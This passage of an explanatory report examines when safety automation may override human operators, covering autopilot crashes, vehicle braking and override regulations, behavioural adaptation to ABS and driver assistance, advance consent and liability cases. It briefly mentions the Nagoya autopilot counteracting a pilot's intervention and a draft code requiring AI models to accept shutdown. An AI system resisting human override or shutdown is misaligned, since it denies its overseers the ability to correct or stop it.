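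The crew disconnected the autopilot after about half a minute, but the stabiliser stayed where it was. As the aircraft slowed, an automatic protection against stalling increased the thrust, which pushed the nose up further because the engines hang below the wings. The captain took over and tried to climb away. The nose rose above 50°, the aircraft stalled, and 264 of the 271 people on board died.

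Airbus already knew about the hazard from three earlier incidents. In 1993 it had offered airlines a modification that allowed pilots to disconnect the autopilot in go-around mode above 400 feet by pushing firmly on the column. China Airlines had not yet installed it, and the authorities made it compulsory only after the crash.

An override that is too easy to trigger is also dangerous. In 1972, the crew of an Eastern Air Lines TriStar were busy with a faulty landing-gear light over the Florida Everglades. One of them probably leaned on the control column, which released the autopilot's hold on altitude. Nobody noticed the slow descent, and 101 people died. If operators can override a machine by pushing on the controls, the force required should therefore be too high to reach by accident, and an alert should show whether the operator or the machine is in control.

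### What the law requires

The 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic requires drivers to control their vehicles. Read strictly, that duty could rule out a car that brakes or steers against the driver's wishes. Under an amendment in force since March 2016 (Article 8, paragraph 5bis), a system that influences how the vehicle is driven complies if it meets the international technical regulations for vehicles or, failing that, if the driver can override it or switch it off.

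The treaty does not demand an override in every case, because a system can qualify by the technical route alone, but the technical rules often require one anyway. UN Regulation No. 152 requires automatic emergency braking to let the driver interrupt both the warning and the braking by any positive action that shows awareness of the emergency, such as flooring the accelerator or using the indicator. Carmakers may also fit an off switch, but it must take at least two deliberate actions to use, and the system must come back on the next time the car is started.

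The United States is not a party to the 1968 convention, and its braking standard, FMVSS 127, takes almost the opposite approach to the UN rule. It bans a dedicated off switch, to keep drivers from disabling the system for good, but does not require carmakers to let the driver interrupt the braking once it has started, though many do. The UN rule does require this, as a safeguard against false activations. A carmaker can satisfy both rules by letting the driver cancel any single intervention but not turn off the whole system.

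Newer rules require people to be able to stop AI systems. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which will apply to high-risk systems from December 2027 at the earliest, requires that the people overseeing them can override their output and halt them in a safe state with a "stop" button or something similar. It also requires that they be aware of the tendency to rely too much on the machine. Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, published in September 2026, requires its models to accept shutdown and to fail a task rather than work around the rules, according to the magazine THE Journal. This would rule out the Nagoya autopilot's error of counteracting a human's intervention. But Nagoya also shows that stopping a machine may not be enough to make the situation safe, and the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado could have held fire but had too little independent information to decide to.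 Where an AI system can do serious harm in seconds, a person will usually be too late to stop it, so designers also need to limit what it can do before anyone has time to respond.

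## Do people take more risks when a machine will step in?

The calculations so far have mostly assumed that people behave the same way with a safety system as without one. But a driver who trusts the car to brake may follow more closely or look at a phone, and the system then prevents fewer crashes than its designers expected. Researchers call such a change behavioural adaptation. They agree that it happens but disagree about how much it reduces a system's benefit.

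### How much adaptation to expect

The strongest claim is that people take enough extra risk to cancel the entire safety benefit. The psychologist Gerald Wilde proposed this theory, called risk homeostasis, in the 1970s and 1980s. Wilde (1982), in *The Theory of Risk Homeostasis*, argued that the accident rate ultimately depends only on the level of risk a population is willing to accept. The ILO Encyclopaedia's *Accident Models* (2011) compares this level to the setting on a thermostat. Drivers compare the risk they perceive with the risk they accept, and become more or less careful until the two match. Better brakes therefore reduce accidents only until drivers adjust, just as warmer weather heats a house only until the thermostat responds. Under this theory, permanently lowering the accident rate per hour of driving requires changing the level of risk drivers accept, for example by rewarding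 them for driving without accidents.

Other researchers expect people to use up only part of the benefit. The traffic safety researcher Leonard Evans, in a chapter published as Science Serving Society's *User Responses to Changes in Traffic Systems* (1991), describes the possibilities with one number, f:

actual change in safety = (1 + f) × the change expected if nobody adapts

If f is 0, nobody adapts. If it is −1, adaptation cancels the whole benefit, as risk homeostasis predicts. Below −1, the measure does harm.

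Real cases fall all along this range. In one experiment, drivers had to decide when it was too late to cross in front of an oncoming car. A more powerful engine gave them an extra 0.50 seconds of safety margin, but they accepted gaps 0.37 seconds shorter, which used up about three-quarters of it. Swedish drivers with studded tyres took a curve faster than drivers without them but still kept a larger margin against skidding. A third study compared 400 painted pedestrian crossings with 400 unpainted ones. After allowing for how many people used each, it found that about twice as many pedestrians were hit on the painted ones, probably because the paint reassured pedestrians without making drivers more careful.

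Leonard Evans thinks the evidence refutes risk homeostasis. The US traffic death rate per mile travelled was about ten times as high in 1921 as in 1988, and he argues that converting miles to hours could not eliminate the difference. He also complains that the theory's defenders changed it whenever data contradicted it. The ILO Encyclopaedia replies that accidents per head of population have shown no downward trend. That is a weaker test, because the rate per head can stay level if people drive more miles in safer cars.

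People can relax one precaution in response to another without trying to restore a preferred level of risk. *People interact closer when a face mask is worn*, a study from the Covid-19 pandemic, distinguishes this observable behaviour from that explanation for it. It found that people stood closer to someone wearing a mask, but that this offset the mask's protection only partly at best.

### Taking more risk and watching less

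A driver can adapt to automatic braking in two ways. One is to take more risk, by driving faster or closer to the car ahead, which creates new dangers. The other is to rely on the machine to watch the road, which creates no new dangers but means the driver notices fewer of the existing ones.

People can rely on a machine without feeling more daring. In Inagaki's cruise-control experiment, the students braked late when an expected alert did not come. They had stopped checking for themselves, but they were not driving more aggressively. A roadside speed measurement would detect more aggressive driving but not the lack of checking, and a camera that monitors the driver's eyes would do the reverse.

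### The break-even sum

Suppose a system prevents a fraction e of the crashes that would otherwise happen, and that adaptation makes people meet danger (1 + r) times as often, counting both new dangers and existing ones they no longer notice. The number of crashes then changes by a factor of:

(1 − e) × (1 + r)

If a system prevents a fraction e of crashes, its benefit disappears when dangerous encounters increase by a fraction r = e ÷ (1 − e). For a system that prevents 10% of crashes, that is an increase of 11%. For one that prevents half, dangerous encounters would have to double, and for one that prevents 90%, they would have to become ten times as frequent. Adaptation is therefore a much greater threat to weak systems than to strong ones.

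Partial adaptation by drivers still reduces the benefit. With e at 0.5 and r at 0.2, crashes fall by 40% instead of 50%, a loss of one fifth of the benefit (f = −0.2).

Risk homeostasis implies that people always take enough extra risk to cancel a system's safety benefit, however good the system is. This is hard to believe of a very effective system, because drivers would have to become several times more reckless without noticing that anything was wrong.

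### Anti-lock brakes

The most closely studied case is the anti-lock braking system (ABS). In an emergency, many drivers brake so hard that the wheels lock and they can no longer steer. ABS releases and reapplies the brakes many times a second to keep the wheels turning. It performed very well on test tracks, and one German forecast was that it would prevent 10% to 15% of severe crashes.

*Improved safety through improved technical measures* describes a test of Wilde's theory. The researchers randomly assigned Munich taxi drivers to cars with and without ABS and collected accident data from 1981 to 1983. Random assignment was important because drivers who choose to buy ABS may differ from those who don't, which may explain why German insurers had found more crashes among cars with ABS.

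Among the taxis with ABS, some types of accident became rarer and others more common, with no overall change. According to Wilde's later book *Target Risk* (1994), the company's taxis had 747 accidents in all. The researchers identified six ways drivers had compensated, including paying less attention because they felt safer.

The study supports risk homeostasis less strongly than it seems to. If the two groups were equally large and ABS had prevented 10% of accidents, we would expect about 393 accidents without it and 354 with it. Chance alone produces a difference of that size fairly often, so the study could easily have missed a real benefit. Leonard Evans also reports that the accidents ABS seemed to cause in the study were milder than those it prevented, which would mean less harm overall, while Wilde reports no difference in severity.

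Crash statistics from the United States cover far more vehicles. Kahane and Dang (2009), in *The Long-Term Effect of ABS in Passenger Cars and LTVs*, compared cars with and without ABS, using national crash data for 1995 to 2007:

| Crashes involving passenger cars | Change with ABS |
|---|---|
| All fatal crashes | −1% (not significant) |
| Fatal, car runs off the road | +9% |
| Fatal, car runs off a wet, snowy or icy road | +34% |
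| Fatal, car hits a pedestrian, cyclist or animal | −13% |
| Fatal, car at fault in a collision with another vehicle on a wet, snowy or icy road | −12% |
| All crashes, including non-fatal ones | −6% |

Researchers tested whether drivers with ABS went faster in the wet, which could explain the increase in cars running off the road, and found no significant difference. Mazzae, Garrott and colleagues (2001), in *NHTSA Light Vehicle Antilock Brake System Research Program Task 7.1*, measured the speed of passing cars in Ohio with a laser gun and used the number plates to find out which had ABS. Cars with ABS were slightly faster at every site, but the difference was not significant on wet or dry roads. In another NHTSA experiment, people drove instrumented cars for a month with ABS and a month without. Their speed, following distance and lane changes did not differ significantly.

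Mazzae and colleagues' conclusion that adaptation cannot explain the extra crashes goes further than their data allow. By a common rule of thumb, fatal crashes rise with the fourth power of average speed, so drivers would need to go only about 2% faster, or 1.3 mph at 60 mph, to produce a 9% increase. A roadside survey could miss a difference that small, and the faint trend they found was toward faster driving.

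There are other possible explanations. Many drivers at first did not know how to use ABS, and pumped the pedal or let go when it began to vibrate. The increase in fatal run-off-road crashes was 28% in the early 1990s, before a public campaign taught people to keep pressing the pedal. A British study by TRL, a transport research laboratory, found more accidents among older men and women driving cars with ABS, even when they knew about the system, and suggested that physical differences between drivers might play a part. Panicking drivers who can still steer may also steer off the road. In NHTSA's tests drivers did sometimes turn the wheel too far, but few left the road as a result. Kahane and Dang wrote in 2009 that they still had no convincing explanation.

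Electronic stability control did much better. It detects when a car starts to skid and brakes individual wheels to bring it back into line, without asking the driver. NHTSA estimated that it cut fatal run-off-road crashes by 36% in cars and by 70% in light trucks and vans. Kahane and Dang combine the figure for cars with the harm from ABS, as above: (1 + 0.09) × (1 − 0.36) = 0.70, a net reduction of 30%. Fatal crashes of all types fell by 14% in cars with stability control. If drivers had been restoring a fixed level of risk, other crashes should have increased enough to cancel out the reduction.

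### What the driver can feel

Stability control and ABS share most of their hardware but have had different results, possibly because people adapt to changes they can feel. Leonard Evans expected drivers to respond to better brakes, tyres and headlights, because they notice the difference whenever they drive. He knew of no measurable response to safety measures that road users cannot notice, such as a protective beam inside a car door.

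By this reasoning, stability control gives drivers little to adapt to, because most of them seldom skid. Automatic emergency braking should be similar. At the illustrative rates used earlier, drivers would rarely feel it act, and when they did it would usually be braking by mistake, which is more likely to make them distrust the system than rely on it. Adaptive cruise control gives drivers far more to adapt to, because they feel it working for the whole journey.

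ABS rarely activates in ordinary driving, and a NHTSA telephone survey found that many drivers did not know whether their car had it. People can hardly take advantage of a system they don't know they have, which may be why the Ohio drivers behaved alike with or without ABS. The Munich taxi drivers drove for a living, in all weather, and had many more chances to learn what their brakes could do.

People can also take more risks because they know about a system, even if they don't feel it working. In a closed-course experiment that Mazzae and colleagues cite, people who had heard about the benefits of ABS and practised with it drove faster and braked later than people with ordinary brakes. Leonard Evans recalls that he came closest to a rear-end collision as a passenger in a car demonstrating an experimental radar brake.

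What a system protects against also seems to matter. A seat belt makes a crash less deadly but no less likely, and Leonard Evans puts f for seat-belt laws between −0.1 and 0.2, which is close to no adaptation. However, the ILO Encyclopaedia cites a study in which people who did not usually wear belts drove faster when made to wear them. Results for bicycle helmets are also mixed. In *Wearing a Bicycle Helmet Can Increase Risk Taking and Sensation Seeking*, Gamble and Walker (2016) gave people an eye tracker mounted on either a helmet or a baseball cap. Those wearing the helmet scored higher on laboratory tests of risk-taking, although it could not protect them from anything in the tests. But other researchers found that helmets made no difference to cyclists' speed on real roads.

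### Driver assistance today

The evidence on current systems broadly fits the idea that constant assistance changes behaviour more than rare intervention does. In 2021, IIHS reported that about 40 drivers in the Boston area were 24% more likely to exceed the speed limit on motorways when adaptive cruise control was on. The drivers set the speed, so they chose to take more risk, although the system also keeps a distance from the car ahead that some drivers would not.

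The clearest evidence that drivers pay less attention when a machine is helping comes from cars that combine adaptive cruise control with lane keeping. In *Investigating the impact of driving automation systems on distracted driving behaviors* (2021), Dunn, Dingus and colleagues studied recordings of everyday driving. Owners who were used to the systems were nearly twice as likely to do something distracting when the systems were on as when they were off. People who had borrowed a car with the systems for a few weeks showed no increase, which suggests that reliance grows with experience. If so, short simulator experiments would underestimate it.

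Insurance data give little reason to think this kind of assistance makes up for the distraction. In 2024 IIHS and its sister organisation, the Highway Loss Data Institute, found little evidence that combining the two functions prevents crashes, whereas automatic emergency braking has a large effect. However, people mostly use the combination on motorways, where crashes are already rare, so there may be fewer for it to prevent.

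Warnings seem to fall in between. One study of everyday driving found no evidence that collision warnings changed how often people braked hard. *Evaluation of assistance systems allowing older drivers to intercept moving inter-vehicular space* used a simulator to test a display that helped drivers cross an intersection through a gap in traffic. Drivers left slightly less margin with the display than without it, and the difference was largest among older drivers.

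In the broadest study, *Are car safety systems associated with more speeding violations?* (2023), Vertlib, Rosenzweig and colleagues matched all the speeding tickets that Israeli police issued in 2018 to 6,318 car models, covering 2.6 million cars. Models with lane-departure, forward-collision or pedestrian warnings had 11% to 14% more speeding tickets than comparable models without them. When the researchers took parking tickets into account, the link held only for models whose drivers also got many parking tickets. They conclude that the systems encourage speeding among people already inclined to break rules.

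The link may have another cause. The comparison did not adjust for car age or engine power, and cars with warning systems tend to be newer. Newer cars were faster in Ohio, whatever brakes they had. The data also describe car models rather than drivers, so they cannot show that the people who parked illegally were the ones who sped.

### Do crash statistics already include adaptation?

A crash rate counts what happened to real drivers, including any who had become careless. The 49% reduction in rear-end crashes that PARTS found is what remains after drivers have followed more closely or looked away. It is a better guide to the benefit than a track test, and there is no need to subtract adaptation from it a second time. The question is how much further adaptation could go before it cancelled what is left:

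| System and type of crash | Measured reduction | Further rise in dangerous encounters that would cancel it |
|---|---|---|
| Lane keeping, single-car road departures | 5% | 5% |
| Automatic braking, injuries to pedestrians and cyclists | 8.5% | 9% |
| Stability control, fatal run-off-road crashes in cars | 36% | 56% |
| Automatic braking, rear-end crashes | 49% | 96% |

These figures miss some adaptation, though. If people drive more because they feel safer, they strike other cars more often but are also struck from behind more often, so the ratio that PARTS uses stays the same. A driver who learns to look away in a car with automatic braking may also do so in one without it. Any resulting crashes would count against cars without the system and make the system look better than it is.

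The most important gap is that PARTS counts each type of crash separately. A distracted driver is more likely to have every kind of crash, including those the system cannot prevent. If a third of a driver's crashes are rear-end collisions and automatic braking halves them, it prevents a sixth of the total. If adaptation increases the risk of all crashes equally, a 20% increase cancels that benefit, whereas the risk would have to double if only rear-end collisions were counted. Similarly, a study of ABS that looked only at collisions with other vehicles on wet roads would have rated it a clear success and missed the cars running off the road.

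The total of aircraft saved has the same weakness for fighter pilots, and there it is more serious. Auto GCAS acts so late that few pilots would deliberately rely on it, but they might still watch their height less closely, and interviews about trust cannot rule that out. If the saves have already exceeded the Air Force's forecast, either the forecast was too low or pilots now get into trouble more often. The list of saves would look the same in both cases, but comparing losses and activations per flying hour over the years would help to tell them apart.

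## Can operators consent in advance, and who is responsible for the result?

The American survey on anti-lock brakes found that many drivers do not know which safety systems their car has, so they can hardly have agreed to let those systems act for them. This is a problem for Inagaki, who justifies machine-initiated takeover partly by the operator's advance approval.

### Inagaki's argument

Inagaki makes the argument in one sentence, straight after discussing the Cali crash. Automation may act to keep a system safe without an order, he writes, if the operator "approved beforehand such automatic life-saving actions". Spelled out, the reasoning seems to be:

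1. Before any emergency, the operator approves a kind of life-saving action.
2. In the emergency, the machine has no time to ask.
3. Approval that the operator gave calmly can stand in for approval that they have no time to give.
4. A machine that acts on it is carrying out the operator's decision, so it does not violate their authority.

The last step is stronger than Inagaki needs. He and Sheridan accept that during a machine-initiated takeover the human is not in command, "at least for a while". Advance approval may make the takeover legitimate, but the operator is still not in charge during it.

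### Who has agreed to what?

F-16 pilots with Auto GCAS come closest to completing the first step. They know what the system does and can switch it off, so leaving it on is a fair sign that they approve of it. The 737 MAX pilots who had never heard of MCAS could not have approved it.

Most drivers are somewhere in between. They rarely see emergency braking act and, as Inagaki points out, may know only what a car dealer told them or may never have read the manual. Reading it may not be enough, since drivers in Muslim and Itoh's long experiment stopped crashing only after practical training. Someone who hires or borrows a car has probably not read anything, and the owner's approval does not apply to them.

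Mandatory systems leave drivers even less choice, because regulators have in effect decided for them. Regulators can also keep a system from drivers who would have approved it. Inagaki reports that carmakers in Japan limited early automatic braking to making collisions less severe, because the authorities feared that drivers would rely on a system that prevented collisions.

Passengers and other road users have not consented, and the driver cannot consent for them, but they never consented to the driver's mistakes either. When automatic braking halves the number of crashes in which a car hits the one ahead, many of the people it protects are in the other car. The best justification to them is that the system lowers their risk, a reason that holds without anyone's consent. For it to hold, false activations must be rare, because much of the harm they cause falls on the driver behind.

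Approval of "life-saving actions", taken literally, also covers only the cases where the machine is right. At the illustrative rates used earlier, a driver would experience about ten false activations for every true one. Authorising the system therefore means accepting its errors too, and nobody can tell drivers how common those errors are in their model of car.

The approval can also go out of date. *Smart Collaboration Between Humans and Machines Based on Mutual Understanding* (Inagaki, 2008) notes that people's abilities change with age and even from hour to hour, and that machines change too. In 2021, a Tesla software update made cars brake unexpectedly, changing a system their owners had already accepted.

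### When the operator seems to have changed their mind

Inagaki separates a machine's authority to act when a human cannot from its authority to prevent a human from doing what they want. He sees no serious concerns about the first but calls the second potentially controversial. Advance approval helps explain the difference. When a driver has not braked, their earlier approval is the best available evidence of what they want, but steering into the next lane is newer evidence that contradicts the approval.

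People normally expect a later decision to replace an earlier one, unless the later one was a slip, like pressing the wrong pedal. A driver may have a good reason to change lanes, such as avoiding a child in the road, and probably didn't consider that situation when agreeing to lane-change blocking in the showroom.

Soft protection handles this better than hard protection because the driver can withdraw approval by pushing harder. That only works if the driver has time to push, so the approval argument is strongest for interventions that are brief, easy to recognise and limited to failures to act.

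### The operator as crumple zone

Approval in advance does not settle who is responsible for the result. Under the design principles of Japan's Advanced Safety Vehicle project, the driver is responsible for safe driving and is expected to monitor the assistance while it acts. In an emergency, the driver has no time to carry out that duty. Inagaki and Sheridan's doubt about blaming someone who had authority but almost no time applies here too.

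Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that the nearest human operator in a complex automated system can absorb the blame when it fails, and often does. This protects the reputation of the technology, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash.

One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The operators thought there was too much water and shut off emergency pumps that had started automatically. More than a third of the uranium core melted. Early headlines blamed human error, and a local journalist later said that the plant would have saved itself if the operators had not intervened. But the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level, so operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full.

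Elish finds a similar problem in the rules for certifying autopilots. An autopilot counts as working correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. If the pilot then fails, as on Air France 447, the autopilot has not malfunctioned under the rules, so only the pilot is left to blame.

Elish also gives a counterexample. The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine of the 1980s, gave patients massive overdoses, and the press blamed the computer. The accidents became public almost two years after the first overdose, when investigators had already traced the fault to the manufacturer. People may therefore blame operators mainly when a dramatic accident makes news before anyone understands its cause. Elish relies mostly on American press coverage of a few famous accidents, which is good evidence that such blame occurs but not of how often.

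### Measuring the human share

The responsibility model of Douer and Meyer replaces the question of blame with a narrower one: how much did the human contribute to what the system did? They call this causal responsibility and separate it from role responsibility, meaning the duties that someone has assigned to the operator. Their measure is:

human share = uncertainty about the outcome once one knows everything the machine did ÷ total uncertainty about the outcome

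They measure uncertainty as entropy, in bits. A yes-or-no outcome has 1 bit of entropy if both answers are equally likely and 0 if one is certain. The share is 0 if the machine's behaviour fully determines the outcome and 1 if the two are unrelated.

Suppose a weapon system classifies 100 objects and an operator decides whether to fire at each:

| Machine's classification | Operator fires | Operator holds fire |
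|---|---|---|
| Target (20 objects) | 18 | 2 |
| Not a target (80 objects) | 4 | 76 |

The operator fires at 22 of the 100 objects, so the total uncertainty about the operator's decision is 0.76 bits. Knowing the machine's classification reduces it to 0.32 bits. The human share is 0.32 ÷ 0.76, or 42%. If the operator had always followed the machine, the share would be 0%, although the operator would still have made every decision to fire.

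Douer and Meyer also calculated the share for an ideally rational operator, in a setting where a fifth of the objects are real targets. It depends mostly on how well each party can tell targets from other objects:

- If both are equally good and fairly accurate, the human share is 40% to 60%.
- If the machine is more than twice as good, the share falls below 20%.
- If the machine is more than three times as good, the share is close to zero.

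This model ignores time, so it gives the same result whether the operator must approve each shot or can only veto it. With a short veto window, the operator will often be too slow, which should lower the human share further. If a car brakes before the driver can act, and the driver cannot override it, the driver's share of that action is zero.

The measure is limited as a basis for blame because it shows how much the operator affected the outcome but not whether the operator acted well. In the table, the operator disagreed with the machine six times, and the share would be 42% whether all six decisions corrected the machine's errors or all six were mistakes. The measure is also an average over many events, while an accident inquiry examines only one. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (Douer and Meyer, 2023) therefore adds measures for judging a single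 past interaction.

People's sense of their own responsibility mostly follows the model. In the laboratory experiments of *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019), the calculated share of responsibility correlated strongly with how much participants contributed and how responsible they felt. The exception was participants who were poor at the task but had a very good machine, because they relied on it too little. Douer and Meyer warn that holding people responsible for outcomes they barely influenced can expose them to unjustified legal liability and needless self-blame.

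### Tracing responsibility to the people behind the machine

Nyholm (2017), in *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems*, argues that someone is still responsible even if the operator's share is close to zero. Machines like automated cars pursue goals that people set, under the supervision of people who can stop or change them. Nyholm compares this to an adult who gets a child to rob a bank. The child holds the gun and does most of the work, but the adult started and supervised the robbery and is responsible for it.

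Which human is responsible depends on the arrangement. After a fatal crash in 2016, Tesla said that its customer was "always in control and responsible". Nyholm thinks this makes sense if the driver really is supervising and would take over when necessary. After one of Google's self-driving cars hit a bus the same year, the company accepted some responsibility, which makes sense for a car that its makers monitor and update.

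Nyholm suggests asking who supervises the machine, who can stop it, whose preferences it follows, who can best observe its behaviour and who understands how it works. For emergency braking, the answer is mostly the manufacturer, which sets the thresholds, holds the test data and can change the software. The driver can perhaps stop it, but rarely in time. Nyholm accepts that a real gap in responsibility could arise with machines that nobody can control or stop. Automatic braking is not such a machine, because its makers can still correct it after the event.

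Porter (2021), in *Moral responsibility for unforeseen harms caused by autonomous systems*, traces responsibility to the decision to delegate. The user who hands over a task and the people who designed and approved the system for it share responsibility for the result, even if none of them foresaw the harm or could control the machine when it happened. They deserve blame if they were negligent, if they left moral values out of their risk assessment, or if the purpose did not justify the risk.

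On this view, an operator who approves a takeover in advance also accepts part of the responsibility for it, so Inagaki's argument is less favorable to operators than it first appears. The same view gives a reason to hold regulators and manufacturers more responsible for systems that drivers cannot refuse, because the regulators and manufacturers made most of the decision.

### What courts have done

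American aviation rules make the pilot in command "directly responsible" for the aircraft, and Elish reports that courts have consistently treated this rule as settling who is liable. On the road, a driver is usually liable for negligence, and a manufacturer for a defective product. A crash after a takeover can involve both kinds of liability.

In March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. According to the NTSB's preliminary report, the software determined 1.3 seconds before impact that the car needed to brake hard. Uber had disabled emergency braking under computer control to avoid erratic behaviour, and the system was not designed to alert the safety driver. Elish adds that Uber's software also disabled the Volvo's own braking system, which would probably have stopped the car in time. A warning at 1.3 seconds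 would have come too late for most drivers, because stopping from about 43 mph at 8 m/s² required braking to start about 1.2 seconds before impact.

Prosecutors decided in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable. The safety driver, who had been looking down, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. The outcome fits Elish's pattern, although the driver's job was to watch the road and an attentive person might have seen Herzberg earlier.

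In 2019, a Tesla on Autopilot failed to stop at a junction in Key Largo, Florida, and hit a parked car, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injuring her boyfriend. The driver was reaching for a dropped phone with his foot on the accelerator. Tesla argued that he alone was to blame and that pressing the pedal had overridden the system. In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami found the driver two-thirds responsible and Tesla one-third, and ordered the company to pay about $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages.

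In 2022, the Arizona Supreme Court allowed a family to sue the maker of a Jeep that had run into their stopped car and killed a child. The family argued that automatic braking, then an optional extra, should have been standard. The court decided only that federal law did not block the claim, but its ruling means that a manufacturer may in principle be liable for leaving such a system out.

In November 2021, Boeing accepted sole liability for compensating the families of the people who died on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, which crashed after an automated flight control system activated falsely. Boeing agreed not to blame the pilots or the airline, and the families gave up claims for punitive damages. American investigators nevertheless thought the crew could have recovered control of the plane.

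False braking in cars rarely leads to such a clear result. Many American states presume that the driver behind is at fault in a rear-end crash. A driver who hits a car that braked for no reason may therefore have to prove that the other car's system malfunctioned, using data that the manufacturer controls. A new EU directive will make such claims easier in Europe for products sold from 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product and allows courts to order companies to disclose evidence and to presume a defect when technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove.

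Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the person in the driving seat will generally not be criminally liable for how an authorised car drives itself. If the car asks them to take over, it must give them enough time to do so before they become responsible again. This protection does not cover a driver whose ordinary car suddenly brakes or steers by itself.
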